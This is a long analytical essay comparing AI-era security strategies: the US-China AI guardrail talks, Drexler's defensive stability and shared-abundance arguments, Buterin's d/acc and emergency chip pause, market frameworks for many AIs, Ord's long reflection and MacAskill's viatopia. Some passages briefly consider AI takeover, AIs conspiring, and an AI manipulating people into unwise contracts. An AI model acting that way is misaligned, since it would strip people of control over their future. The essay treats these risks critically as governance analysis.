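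The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower understanding, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

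The narrower version is close to the human approval requirement that Hendrycks and colleagues want for severe attacks. The broader one would restrict many of the drones and automated defences that they would allow. Bessent gave the broader version in remarks to CNBC that bind neither government. None of the commitments announced at the two summits would stop either country from starting an intelligence recursion or fortifying its data centres.

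## Defensive stability and shared abundance

MAIM would keep the great powers exposed to one another's sabotage so that none of them would dare to pursue superintelligence. Drexler would rather remove their reasons for pursuing it. He argues that advanced AI could make everyone so rich that a rival's share would hardly be worth fighting over, and could also build defences no rival could get through. Incentives and defences would then prevent much of what MIRI's draft treaty would prevent with bans. Drexler is mainly concerned with the years when AI can already redesign armies and industries, but he wants governments to have plans ready before then.

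### Dividing a thousandfold gain

Drexler made the economic half of his case in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 article with the same title. He imagines two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. He values each party's holdings by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

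Suppose that two parties each start with half of the total, and that each one's gain or loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which its holdings change. If one party takes 90%, it gains 0.59, while the other drops to 10% and loses 1.61. If the total first grows a thousandfold, a party gains 6.91 with half and 7.50 with 90%. Settling for half therefore gives a party 92% of the gain it would get from taking 90%.

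| Total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from a 90% share | Change for the party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50% larger | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.91 | 7.50 | +5.30 |

In the last row, even the party with the small share is 200 times richer than before. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's term "paretotopian" is slightly looser and describes an outcome in which almost everyone gains and almost no one loses.

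Trying to take 90% is also risky, because the others may resist and the conflict could destroy the gains. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the party where it started. If resources have grown by only 50%, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 41%. If they have grown a thousandfold, the chance has to be above 92%, and higher still if the conflict could also destroy what people already own.

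The temptation to take more does not shrink, however. Moving from a 50% share to 90% adds 0.59 at any scale, and only the amount at risk has grown. Drexler accepts that his argument requires the parties to decide, in effect, once about the whole expansion. If the same growth came as ten doublings and the parties bargained afresh over each one, an equal share would be worth 0.69 each time and a 90% share 1.28, so the equal share would be worth only 54% as much. His case also depends on AI making growth much faster, because a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years at 3.5% a year, which he gives as the usual rate of world growth.

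He reasonably answers part of this by arguing that someone living on $100,000 a year would probably care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. If so, the logarithm overstates how appealing greed looks from today. But people who had grown used to $100 million might see it differently, and the first row of the table would then apply to them again.

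Some goods also stay scarce as the world gets richer. Drexler thinks people who care about their rank could keep it while everyone's standard of living rose. In the talk, he imagines billionaires building starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". A ruler who wants obedience may see a neighbour's new wealth as a loss, because rich neighbours are harder to command.

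### The security dilemma

A government that wanted only its fair share might still arm itself, because it could not be sure what its neighbours wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

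Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first. | The dilemma is milder, because new forces protect their owner more than they threaten others. Most of history looks like this. |
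| **Forces look different** | Peaceful states can choose defensive forces, but aggression may still succeed. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, applies this scheme to AI. He hopes that advanced AI will move the world from the top left of the table to the bottom right, which is defensive stability. AI would do this by designing defences that protect without threatening, such as short-range interceptors that could shoot down incoming missiles but not reach a neighbour's territory, and by helping inspectors confirm that they are only defences.

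Leaders' beliefs about defence matter as much as the weapons they have. Jervis thinks Europe could have been doubly stable before 1914, since France and Germany could both have made their borders very hard to cross, but their leaders believed that attack had the advantage and planned accordingly. Drexler likewise thinks governments race because they assume mutual defence is impossible. The parallel supports Drexler's emphasis on changing what officials believe, but the defensive technology already existed in 1914, while most of the defences he has in mind do not exist.

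Under nuclear deterrence, some defences threaten other states, and MAIM's rule against fortifying data centres is based on this idea. Jervis notes that some arms controllers accepted missile defences around missile silos but opposed them around cities, because protected cities would free a state from the fear of retaliation. The first country to complete a perfect shield would therefore frighten the others, even if its intentions were peaceful. Drexler proposes that states deploy defences together and verify one another's progress.

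Drexler also answers the objection that attack may be cheaper than defence. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) points out that people who ask whether a technology favours defence usually assume that both sides build on a similar scale. With AI running the factories, defenders could build vastly more. Suppose that stopping one attack drone costs as much as building ten. Defending against a fixed stock of 1,000 drones would then cost as much as building 10,000, which a much richer society might easily afford. If the attacker could keep building, however, the defender would have to spend ten times as much indefinitely. The defence works in this example because something has stopped the attacker from building more. Drexler accepts that verification and defence together would have to prevent the deployment of new offensive systems, which amounts to a ban.

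Achieving defensive stability between states would have drawbacks too. Jervis expects that if nobody could change the status quo by force, the existing distribution of whatever people value would tend to freeze. Secure borders would protect dictatorships from outside intervention as well as democracies from invasion, so they would do little for people whose own government oppresses them. Drexler acknowledges in his 2018 talk that reducing oppression is a harder task than ending poverty.

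### Inspection that keeps most secrets

States resist inspection partly because an inspector who can confirm that a weapon is harmless may also learn how to copy or defeat it. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal only the information needed for a particular purpose. The tools include automatic redaction, limits on which questions an inspector may ask and how often, fixed periods of access, and records that can be opened only with several parties' permission.

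An inspection of an interceptor factory might use cameras and sensors inside the building that send their data to a sealed computer. The computer would compare each product with an agreed list and report to the foreign inspectors only whether anything unlisted had left the building. If it reported a problem, nobody could see the footage until both governments agreed and the software had removed details of the design. The governments would have to trust the computer instead of each other's word.

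In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues suggest that these tools could also help outsiders audit AI systems or verify where information came from. They recommend treating these tasks as one system of information flows, because separate solutions might leave gaps. *Defense-favoured coordination* goes further and envisages secure AI systems as intermediaries. Rivals could show such a system information too sensitive to show each other, and it could check whether they were keeping an agreement.

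The computer is hard to trust because whoever made its chips or software could have installed a hidden weakness. Drexler hopes that AI will write software and prove mathematically that it works as specified, and that states can start with imperfect hardware checks and gradually improve them. This approach seems more promising for monitoring factories and missiles than for monitoring AI research. Interceptors can be counted on camera, but a new training method may be only a few pages of code, and inspectors can't easily write a rule to detect it if they don't know what they are looking for.

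Drexler does not think that verification is strictly necessary. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of the series, he notes that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace without relying on it as heavily. But deterrence can fail catastrophically, and he prefers security that keeps countries further from war. He also concedes there that abundance gives countries a reason to cooperate but does not make them secure, so his argument needs defensive stability as well as shared abundance.

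### What the payoffs imply

*Coercive Cooperation* gives rough numbers for a choice facing two great powers. Each can cooperate, which here means seeking defensive stability, or try to dominate the other.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets −100, B gets +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | A gets +100, B gets −100 | Each gets +100 or −100, and nobody knows which |

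Drexler doesn't give an average for the race in the bottom right. If each side has an even chance of winning, the average is 0, and it would be lower if the race could end in a war that ruined both.

He concludes that well-informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. His numbers do not quite support this when each side makes a single choice in secret. If A expects B to cooperate, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If A expects B to seek domination, A gets an average of 0 by doing the same and loses 100 by cooperating. A does better by seeking domination in both cases, and B faces the same choice.

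This is the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis contrasts it with the stag hunt, in which all the hunters do best by catching a stag together, and one would leave to chase a rabbit only if he feared that another was about to. Drexler's account of states held back by mistrust sounds like a stag hunt, but the five extra points for domination turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play often makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma because players can punish a cheat in the next round, but there would be no next round after a successful bid for world domination.

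Inspection can change the result. Suppose a secret bid is detected with probability *d*, and detection sends both sides back to the race, which has an average value of 0. The bid is then worth 100 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 95 if *d* is above 5%, a detection rate that even a poor inspectorate might achieve.

The threshold is so low because Drexler assigns domination only a slightly higher value than cooperation. He bases this on material welfare and admits that it may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or recovering sacred territory. The chance of detection would have to exceed 52.5% for a government that valued domination at 200, and 90.5% for one that valued it at 1,000. A state can't verify how much a foreign leader values domination, so a cautious one would have to plan for the higher figures.

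False alarms also raise the required chance of detection. If inspectors had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state and restarting the race, cooperation would be worth 85.5 instead of 95. The required chance would then rise from 5% to 14.5% in the first case and from 52.5% to about 57% in the second.

Drexler's best reply is that a bid for domination may fail even if nobody detects it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argues that states cannot know what AI will soon be able to do, what their rivals have built or stolen, or how two AI-run armies would perform against each other. If an undetected bid succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise led back to the race, it would be worth 80, and cooperation would be better even without inspections. But a government that valued domination at 200 would value the same bid at 160, so inspectors would need about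 a 41% chance of catching it to deter it.

Drexler's main example of uncertainty shows how hard that could be. In 2023, Americans discovered that the Chinese operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. He takes this as evidence that no state can be sure of its lead, but it is equally good evidence that a hostile programme can stay hidden for a long time.

Good defences would help more than inspection alone, because they would also reduce the loss of 100 from misplaced trust. Jervis argues that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what others do and need not react to the first ambiguous sign. If the loss fell to 10, say, a government could risk taking the first step, and the attacker would probably gain less too. On these numbers, Drexler's case is much stronger once the defences exist than while states are still deciding whether to build them.

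### A late change of course

Drexler thinks it would be unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now. He proposes that they keep their present policies while analysts prepare another plan, and change course when the dangers have become too obvious to ignore. Researchers would study defensive systems, and experts from rival countries would discuss them unofficially, so that detailed proposals would be ready when leaders lost faith in the race. Arms companies and intelligence agencies might accept the change because they could get the work of building and inspecting the new defences.

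If one power sees the advantages before the other, it could practise what Drexler calls coercive cooperation, pressing its rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. Drexler prefers to do this by warning the rival that an arms race could destroy both countries. In the distinction he borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, a warning describes what will happen anyway, while a threat promises a punishment that the threatening side might prefer not to carry out. The difference may be less clear to the rival, especially since Drexler would keep ordinary threats available and expects his side to arm more heavily if the rival refuses.

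Timing is the weakest part of the plan. Drexler predicts the rough order in which the necessary abilities will arrive:

1. provably secure software;
2. structured transparency, which depends on that software;
3. enormous productive capacity;
4. the ability to design and deploy new systems at scale;
5. an overwhelming deployment of verified defences, which depends on everything before it.

Defence therefore comes last, after the factories that could build an enormous offensive arsenal. States also have to change course before any of them becomes confident of winning. Drexler warns that a country that expected to lose might attack first, perhaps by exploding a nuclear weapon high above its rival's coast to destroy the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone. He thinks states could redeploy their forces within years, or possibly months. If one side pulled ahead before the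 defences were ready, the plan could not begin safely.

### The bans that remain

Drexler allows that defences may be unable to stop an engineered pandemic once it has begun. In that case, he suggests, advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made a pandemic organism. Gene synthesis is the manufacture of DNA to order, and it is routine in medical research.

This is as strict as anything in MIRI's draft, since it forbids an act, binds every laboratory in the world, and has no end date. Drexler doesn't say who would run the monitoring or what would happen to a country that refused it. He recognizes that the power to intervene everywhere "immediately suggests dystopian prospects", and he relies on structured transparency to limit it. For example, a synthesis machine might compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and report only the matches.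 This would keep a company's ordinary research secret, but someone would still control the list.

His plan needs at least two further prohibitions. His reply about cheap attack implies that states must not deploy new offensive weapons. They must also not hide large factories from inspection, because an economy that can produce defences very quickly could produce weapons just as quickly. These rules would bind governments for as long as defensive stability lasted.

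A harder case is someone who builds a dangerous AI outside the system. Drexler says little about this danger because he regards AI as a resource rather than a single creature with its own aims. In his preferred arrangement, competing models propose plans, people choose between them, specialized systems carry out limited tasks, and other systems look for mistakes. Giving models opposing jobs would make it difficult for them to conspire. This may be a good way to organize AI, but it does not stop anyone from organizing it differently. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists questions he mostly leaves aside, including what happens when people want AI agents that act for themselves and how a world with such vast capabilities might go badly wrong.

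Drexler would reply that the AI guarding against such an agent could be just as capable as the agent. That is reassuring if the defenders have more computers and the agent has to break through strong defences. It is less reassuring if the agent's builders have found a better algorithm, or if the agent starts by releasing a pathogen. The defenders would then need to have found the project in advance, which would again require tracking chips and researchers.

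A reply to Ammann in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* sensibly distinguishes two cases. If inspectors can tell defence from attack, a cooperating community can spend enough on defence even when attack costs less. If attack is so cheap that no affordable defence would work, the community must restrain the technology or give a central authority the power to do so. The more technologies fall into the second case, the longer Drexler's list of bans must be.

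### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to strengthen defence, but he is more suspicious of central authority. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced "d/acc", in which *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technology, but choose the kinds that protect more than they harm and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him complaining that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

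His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has stopped earlier outbreaks, and filters already clean the air in most buildings. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to make the disease die out without officials having to forbid anything. The same approach could protect computers with secure software or help people recognize false information.

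Buterin argues that the three parts of the idea support one another. Decentralization without defence exposes people to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. Centrally controlled defence fails if the centre is the source of the danger. Attempts to slow technology reward whoever cheats, although he accepts that they can work for a time, as nuclear non-proliferation has so far.

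*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the plan depends on people continuing to build only defensive technology, and to approve of others who do the same, long after its present supporters have died. Some cultures, such as religions, have lasted that long, but incentives usually shape what people build. Buterin does propose one useful incentive, which is to make owners partly liable by law if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. Every company with a vulnerable server or laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure it.

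He was more persuaded by another criticism, that AGI might be only three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. In that case, his first choice of regulation is liability for the people who use, supply or develop AI. But he also thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from such rules.

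If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not personal computers, would need weekly electronic signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would cover every chip, so all the chips would stop if any of the three bodies withheld its signature. No government could therefore shut down its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

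This is a prohibition, though a temporary one that would take effect only in an emergency. Its length fits the size of the cut fairly well. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacency. But the pause would do little good if governments used it to prepare for the next race. Any one of the three bodies could also stop hospitals, banks and laboratories that had come to depend on AI, and might use that power to extract concessions. The lock would have to be in the chips before the emergency, so governments would have to agree on it early, even if they hoped never to need it.

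### Voluntary cooperation among many minds

A related proposal extends the market and the constitution to AI systems. Its supporters regard civilization as already a kind of superintelligence, because institutions combine the knowledge of millions of people who pursue different goals. They would admit many AIs into a framework in which anyone may trade, make agreements or decline to deal, and nobody can use force, rather than try to give one supremely powerful AI the right values. To get more resources, an AI would have to offer something in return.

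The framework would need computers that even a very clever attacker could not break into, and a physical shield in which many parties watch one another. It would also have to keep any participant from growing large enough to ignore the rest. Its supporters take the US Constitution as a model because the framers tried more to prevent any ruler from becoming a tyrant than to find perfect rulers. Like Bostrom, these supporters fear that an attempt to create a singleton could start a war.

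The proposal would prohibit only involuntary interaction, which includes theft, hacking, conquest and murder. Fraud is harder to classify. An AI might persuade people to sign contracts that they would reject if they understood them, and each deal would count as voluntary. To prevent this, someone would have to judge which deals are really good for people, which is a large part of the alignment problem that the proposal was meant to avoid.

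People might also have too little to offer. Critics compare them to orangutans, which have abilities of their own but cannot take part in the human economy and have lost much of their forest to it. Supporters reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from specializing and trading even if one does everything better. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, since AIs might outbid them for land and energy. Supporters would therefore also use new technology to strengthen people's abilities.

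Ammann, who wrote her essay with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, is more cautious. She imagines coalitions of people and AIs that invest in both protection and prosperity, to deter attacks and attract new members. She thinks powerful AIs would need some concern for others as well as good incentives. She guesses that the world favours defence, partly because the universe contains so much unclaimed matter and energy that fighting over the Earth would be a waste. A reader replied that algae spread into whatever water they can reach, even if it is contested and there is more elsewhere. Ammann accepts that the balance between attack and defence is an empirical question, and that a decisive advantage for any single actor would defeat her plan.

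## Existential security and the long reflection

Drexler and Buterin want defences for the world's first decades with advanced AI, while the philosopher Toby Ord asks how humanity could stay safe for as long as it exists. His book *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a strategy in three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out which future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. Only after that would it try to fulfil its potential, perhaps across many star systems.

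Ord compares the first phase to fire safety. People have to put out the fires that are already burning, such as the risk of nuclear war, and then fit alarms and sprinklers so that later fires never become serious. He expected the largest risk to come from AI. In 2020 he estimated a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of the future, for an overall risk of 10%.

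### Three ways to lose the future

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*, which shares its title with his book, he pictures all the futures people could still bring about as a huge cloud of paths. A catastrophe permanently shrinks the cloud to a few poor paths. Existential security has to rule out three ways this could happen.

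Extinction leaves only one possible future, because nobody remains to choose another. An unrecoverable collapse would leave survivors who never rebuild civilization. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord says he means a collapse that leaves no civilization anywhere in the world, as was the case 15,000 years ago, and he finds it hard to see how even a nuclear war could cause that. Civilization has also arisen independently at least five times, which suggests it could do so again. But he reports that people's estimates range from a 99.9% chance of recovery to a 90% chance of no recovery, with very little evidence to settle the matter.

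In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but achieves almost none of what it could have. For example, a small group might oppress everyone else and use surveillance and lie detection to make sure nobody could ever remove it. An AI takeover could have the same result. Ord thinks a misaligned AI might keep people alive because they would be among the most interesting things within its reach, but they would no longer decide anything.

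Ord's definition of catastrophe does not cover slow drift. Humanity might follow a mediocre path for millions of years, free to turn back at any time, and never do so. Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential but not a catastrophe, because there was no moment at which the potential was lost, whereas in a dystopia the lock-in itself is the catastrophe. The undesirable evolution that worries Bostrom would therefore fall outside Ord's three outcomes as long as people could still reverse it. Ord's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, thought such a disappointing future almost as likely as a catastrophe. The second phase of the strategy is Ord's main protection against it.

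### A budget for risk

Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Reducing that to 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, would be a great achievement but not enough, because any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain if the future is long enough. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, and the chance of surviving 100,000 years would be less than one in 20,000.

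The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it is 1% in the first century and halves each century after that. The chance of surviving every century is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, or about 98%, because the risks add up to only 2%. In Ord's own example, the risk falls by a tenth each century, so the risks add up to 10% and the chance of surviving is a little over 90%.

| Existential risk | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving without limit |
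|---|---|---|
| 0.01% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 1% in the first century, then a tenth lower each century | 90% | 90% |
| 1% in the first century, then half as much each century | 98% | 98% |
| 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 95% | 0 |

The last row shows that a falling risk can still be too high. These risks shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so survival becomes less and less likely, though the chance would still be about 85% after a billion years. Because the total risk is what matters, a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were extremely low and the future had an end. At one in 100 trillion a year, for example, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

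Ord therefore suggests a strict risk budget for the whole of the future, which each generation must use sparingly. One century as dangerous as he thinks this one is would use up more than eight times the 2% in the halving example. He hopes that later centuries would not have to work ever harder to stay within the budget, because an institution that is good at spotting new dangers protects every century in which it operates, and because humanity may eventually run out of dangerous technologies to discover. These hopes are reasonable, but the budget leaves no room for an institution that works well for 300 years and then decays. The prohibition on the three outcomes is permanent, so somebody always has to enforce it.

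### Choices that have to wait

The philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the idea of the long reflection alongside Ord, bases it on humanity's record of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still believed slavery was justified. People today are probably making equally serious mistakes without noticing. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, applies this to AI. If somebody launched a superintelligence with humanity's 2025 values, later generations with better values might regard the launch as an existential catastrophe.

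The long reflection therefore adds a prohibition on premature irreversible choices. The other prohibitions concern events that nearly everyone would regret, but this one also covers well-intentioned choices that might have good results. Ord's test is whether a bold action could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of humanity's course. Before any such action, people should be sufficiently confident of their broad aims.

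Ord gives two examples from biology. MacAskill's list comes from his interviews and from his book *What We Owe the Future*, which *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length.

| Subject | What has to wait or is ruled out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Human biology | Genetically improving the species, or letting people adopt radically new biological forms (Ord) | Greater intelligence and empathy (MacAskill) |
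| Space | Spreading to other stars (MacAskill) | Debate about whether to go |
| AI | Telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it (MacAskill) | AI that supplies arguments and new moral experiences |
| Culture | One culture becoming strong enough to conquer the rest (MacAskill) | Many different cultures, with fairly free migration between them |
| Persuasion | Lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power (MacAskill) | Open argument |

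The first row shows that the line is hard to draw. MacAskill regards higher intelligence as good on almost any moral view and wants more of it during the reflection. But raising intelligence through heritable gene editing would be the kind of change that Ord wants to postpone.

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) quotes proposed lengths for the reflection that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. MacAskill argues that even 10,000 years would be a negligible loss to a civilization that might last for billions. But a catastrophe could strike before the reflection ended. For a 99% chance of completing 10,000 years, the risk of such a catastrophe would have to average no more than about one in a million a year. Ord estimates that natural disasters alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, pose about that much risk. Over a million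 years, the same natural risk would give humanity a 63% chance of being destroyed unless people built defences against it. One participant in the discussion adds that if most dangers affect only one planet, a ban on settling other planets could make the wait more dangerous.

### Safety that cannot be undone

Ord's sequence of phases assumes that humanity can become safe without first making the irreversible choices it wants to postpone. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts this, because creating a world government able to stop every catastrophe would itself be a momentous choice, and that government might last forever. The reference entry *Long reflection* goes further, arguing that if reducing risk and keeping options open conflict throughout, it makes little sense to treat them as two phases and give one priority.

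Ord would centralize some work on existential risk in international bodies, with options ranging from small agencies to major changes to the UN Security Council. But he opposes running the world as one big country with a single point of control, because this could raise existential risk through global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. He guesses it would be safer to have only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

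How small that minimum could be depends on who can cause a catastrophe. Most of the measures Ord recommended in 2020 were modest, such as renewing a nuclear arms treaty, screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which had a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. But he pointed out that university students had reproduced two major breakthroughs in biotechnology within two years. If tens of thousands of people could one day start a pandemic, the minimum would have to cover all of them, and it would begin to resemble the surveillance that Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

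In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill offered another way to limit the damage, using the example of the convention that wrote the US Constitution. Its delegates made some choices that were hard to undo, but they mostly locked in a method of government that leaves room for debate and change. Ord likewise compares the first two phases to designing a constitution for humanity. Locking in a method is much less dangerous than locking in a ruler or a moral code, but the method still needs enforcers, who might refuse to let anyone amend it.

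AGI makes it harder to keep the phases in order. If the first superintelligence is a Sovereign, which pursues goals for the whole world, its builders have to choose those goals before the reflection begins. Participants in the online discussion also noted that Ord's reflection would take centuries, while AGI would probably arrive much sooner, so its conclusions might come too late to matter.

Ord responds to the problem of choosing goals by arguing that people do not yet need to know what is ultimately good. For now, they only need to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst. MacAskill made a similar point in his earlier interviews. He imagined obedient "lapdog" AIs that could run the economy and help with moral philosophy while people kept the final decision, or handed it over very gradually. This could work if such AIs are possible, but whoever gave them orders in the meantime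 could lock in a great deal.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* takes the opposite view, that people are too flawed to build powerful AI until they have gone through a long process of correcting themselves, which might fail. The flaws it lists include being bad at philosophy and not realizing it. On this view, a ban like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would have to come first, and the reflection would take place while it was in force. One participant in the online discussion suggested that a decades-long moratorium on transformative AI might count as a long reflection, and that medicine and the fight against poverty could continue in the meantime. The drawback is that people would have to reflect without superintelligence, which might do the work much faster.

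Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, gives a reason not to leave all the moral work until later. He argues that if wise and careful people end up in control of the future, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided. The greater danger, in his view, is that events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge.

### Would the reflection ever end?

Hanson thinks the long reflection would require far more control than its supporters admit. Millions of small choices add up to changes that nobody planned and that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, people bought cars because they were convenient, and within a few decades cities had grown up around them. Hanson argues that preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics, and would amount to a world government.

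Hanson also doubts that the long reflection would end. After several centuries, people would be used to a world of discussion without much change, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who could sustain a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

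The best reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that the ban need only cover changes that are irreversible even in principle. Society could still make changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as it kept looking for the truth about where it should be heading. The counter-reply is that whether a change is irreversible always depends on how much effort people would put into reversing it. If no effort is too great, perhaps only extinction is irreversible.

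Hanson's objection is much stronger against a broad version of the reflection than against a narrow one. A government could forbid interstellar launches without controlling how people live, and Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Ord's wording fits a narrow ban of this kind, because people could approve each bold action separately once they were confident enough, with no need for a single vote to end the reflection. MacAskill described a broader aim in an early interview, saying that he wanted as little locked in as possible.

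Even a narrow ban would be hard to maintain if it denied people something they badly wanted. A commenter gives the example of ending ageing, which might change society permanently. But it is difficult to imagine governments funding Alzheimer's research while forbidding anyone to live beyond 120 for the next thousand years.

Some of the disagreement is about values. One defender of the long reflection concedes that a permanent one would be worrying, but prefers it to extinction or to a world where economic competition has destroyed most of what people care about. Another participant would rather have unrestrained competition among brain emulations, as in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, than a reflection that never ended.

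*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also argues that a society without growth might become worse at thinking. Companies lose money when they misjudge their customers, and armies lose battles when they misjudge their enemies. With fewer such tests, ideas might spread because they were enjoyable or won approval. Without growth, people could also get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons. The essay admits that the reflection does not clearly forbid growth, so its argument is mainly a warning against one way of carrying the reflection out. It recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle other galaxies, but settling other galaxies is one of the choices that may be impossible to undo.

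The essay also finds a conflict in MacAskill's list. He values migration partly because it shows which societies people prefer, but he also suggests that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming too populous. The most attractive country might then have to close its borders, and migration would no longer show how attractive it was.

When 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether the reflection would turn into ordinary politics, he agreed that today's political discussion falls far short of what the reflection would need. He wants it to reach conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years or, where disagreement can't be resolved, the best available compromise. He hopes that much of the thinking can happen before anyone can put the answers into practice, because people may fight fiercely over them once they can.

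### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a more general goal than the long reflection. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go next. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

His provisional list has two parts. First, a society should have resources useful for almost any goal: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the capacity to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. Second, it should be able to steer well. To do so, it would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, organize debate so that better arguments win, make decisions in ways that help people get what they value, and be stable enough that nobody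 could easily overturn these arrangements.

Most of these are things to build, whereas the long reflection mainly requires restraint. Viatopia also need not last long. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, points out that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. This would remove much of Hanson's worry about centuries of enforced stability, but only if people trusted the AI enough to rely on it for help with moral questions.

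The same version defines a viatopia numerically as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, but it would not have existential security in Ord's sense. MacAskill's list also includes a very low risk of catastrophe, so it is considerably stricter than his definition.

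Unlike many people who worry about existential risk, he wants power to be widely distributed. He told 80,000 Hours that wanting to concentrate power to get through a dangerous period is "not an insane view". But he thinks that any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral beliefs, that the people who seize total power are often cruel, and that rulers without equals have little reason to reconsider their views. A singleton under one person's control or a pivotal act by one laboratory might therefore prevent extinction but still leave humanity with a poor chance of a good future.

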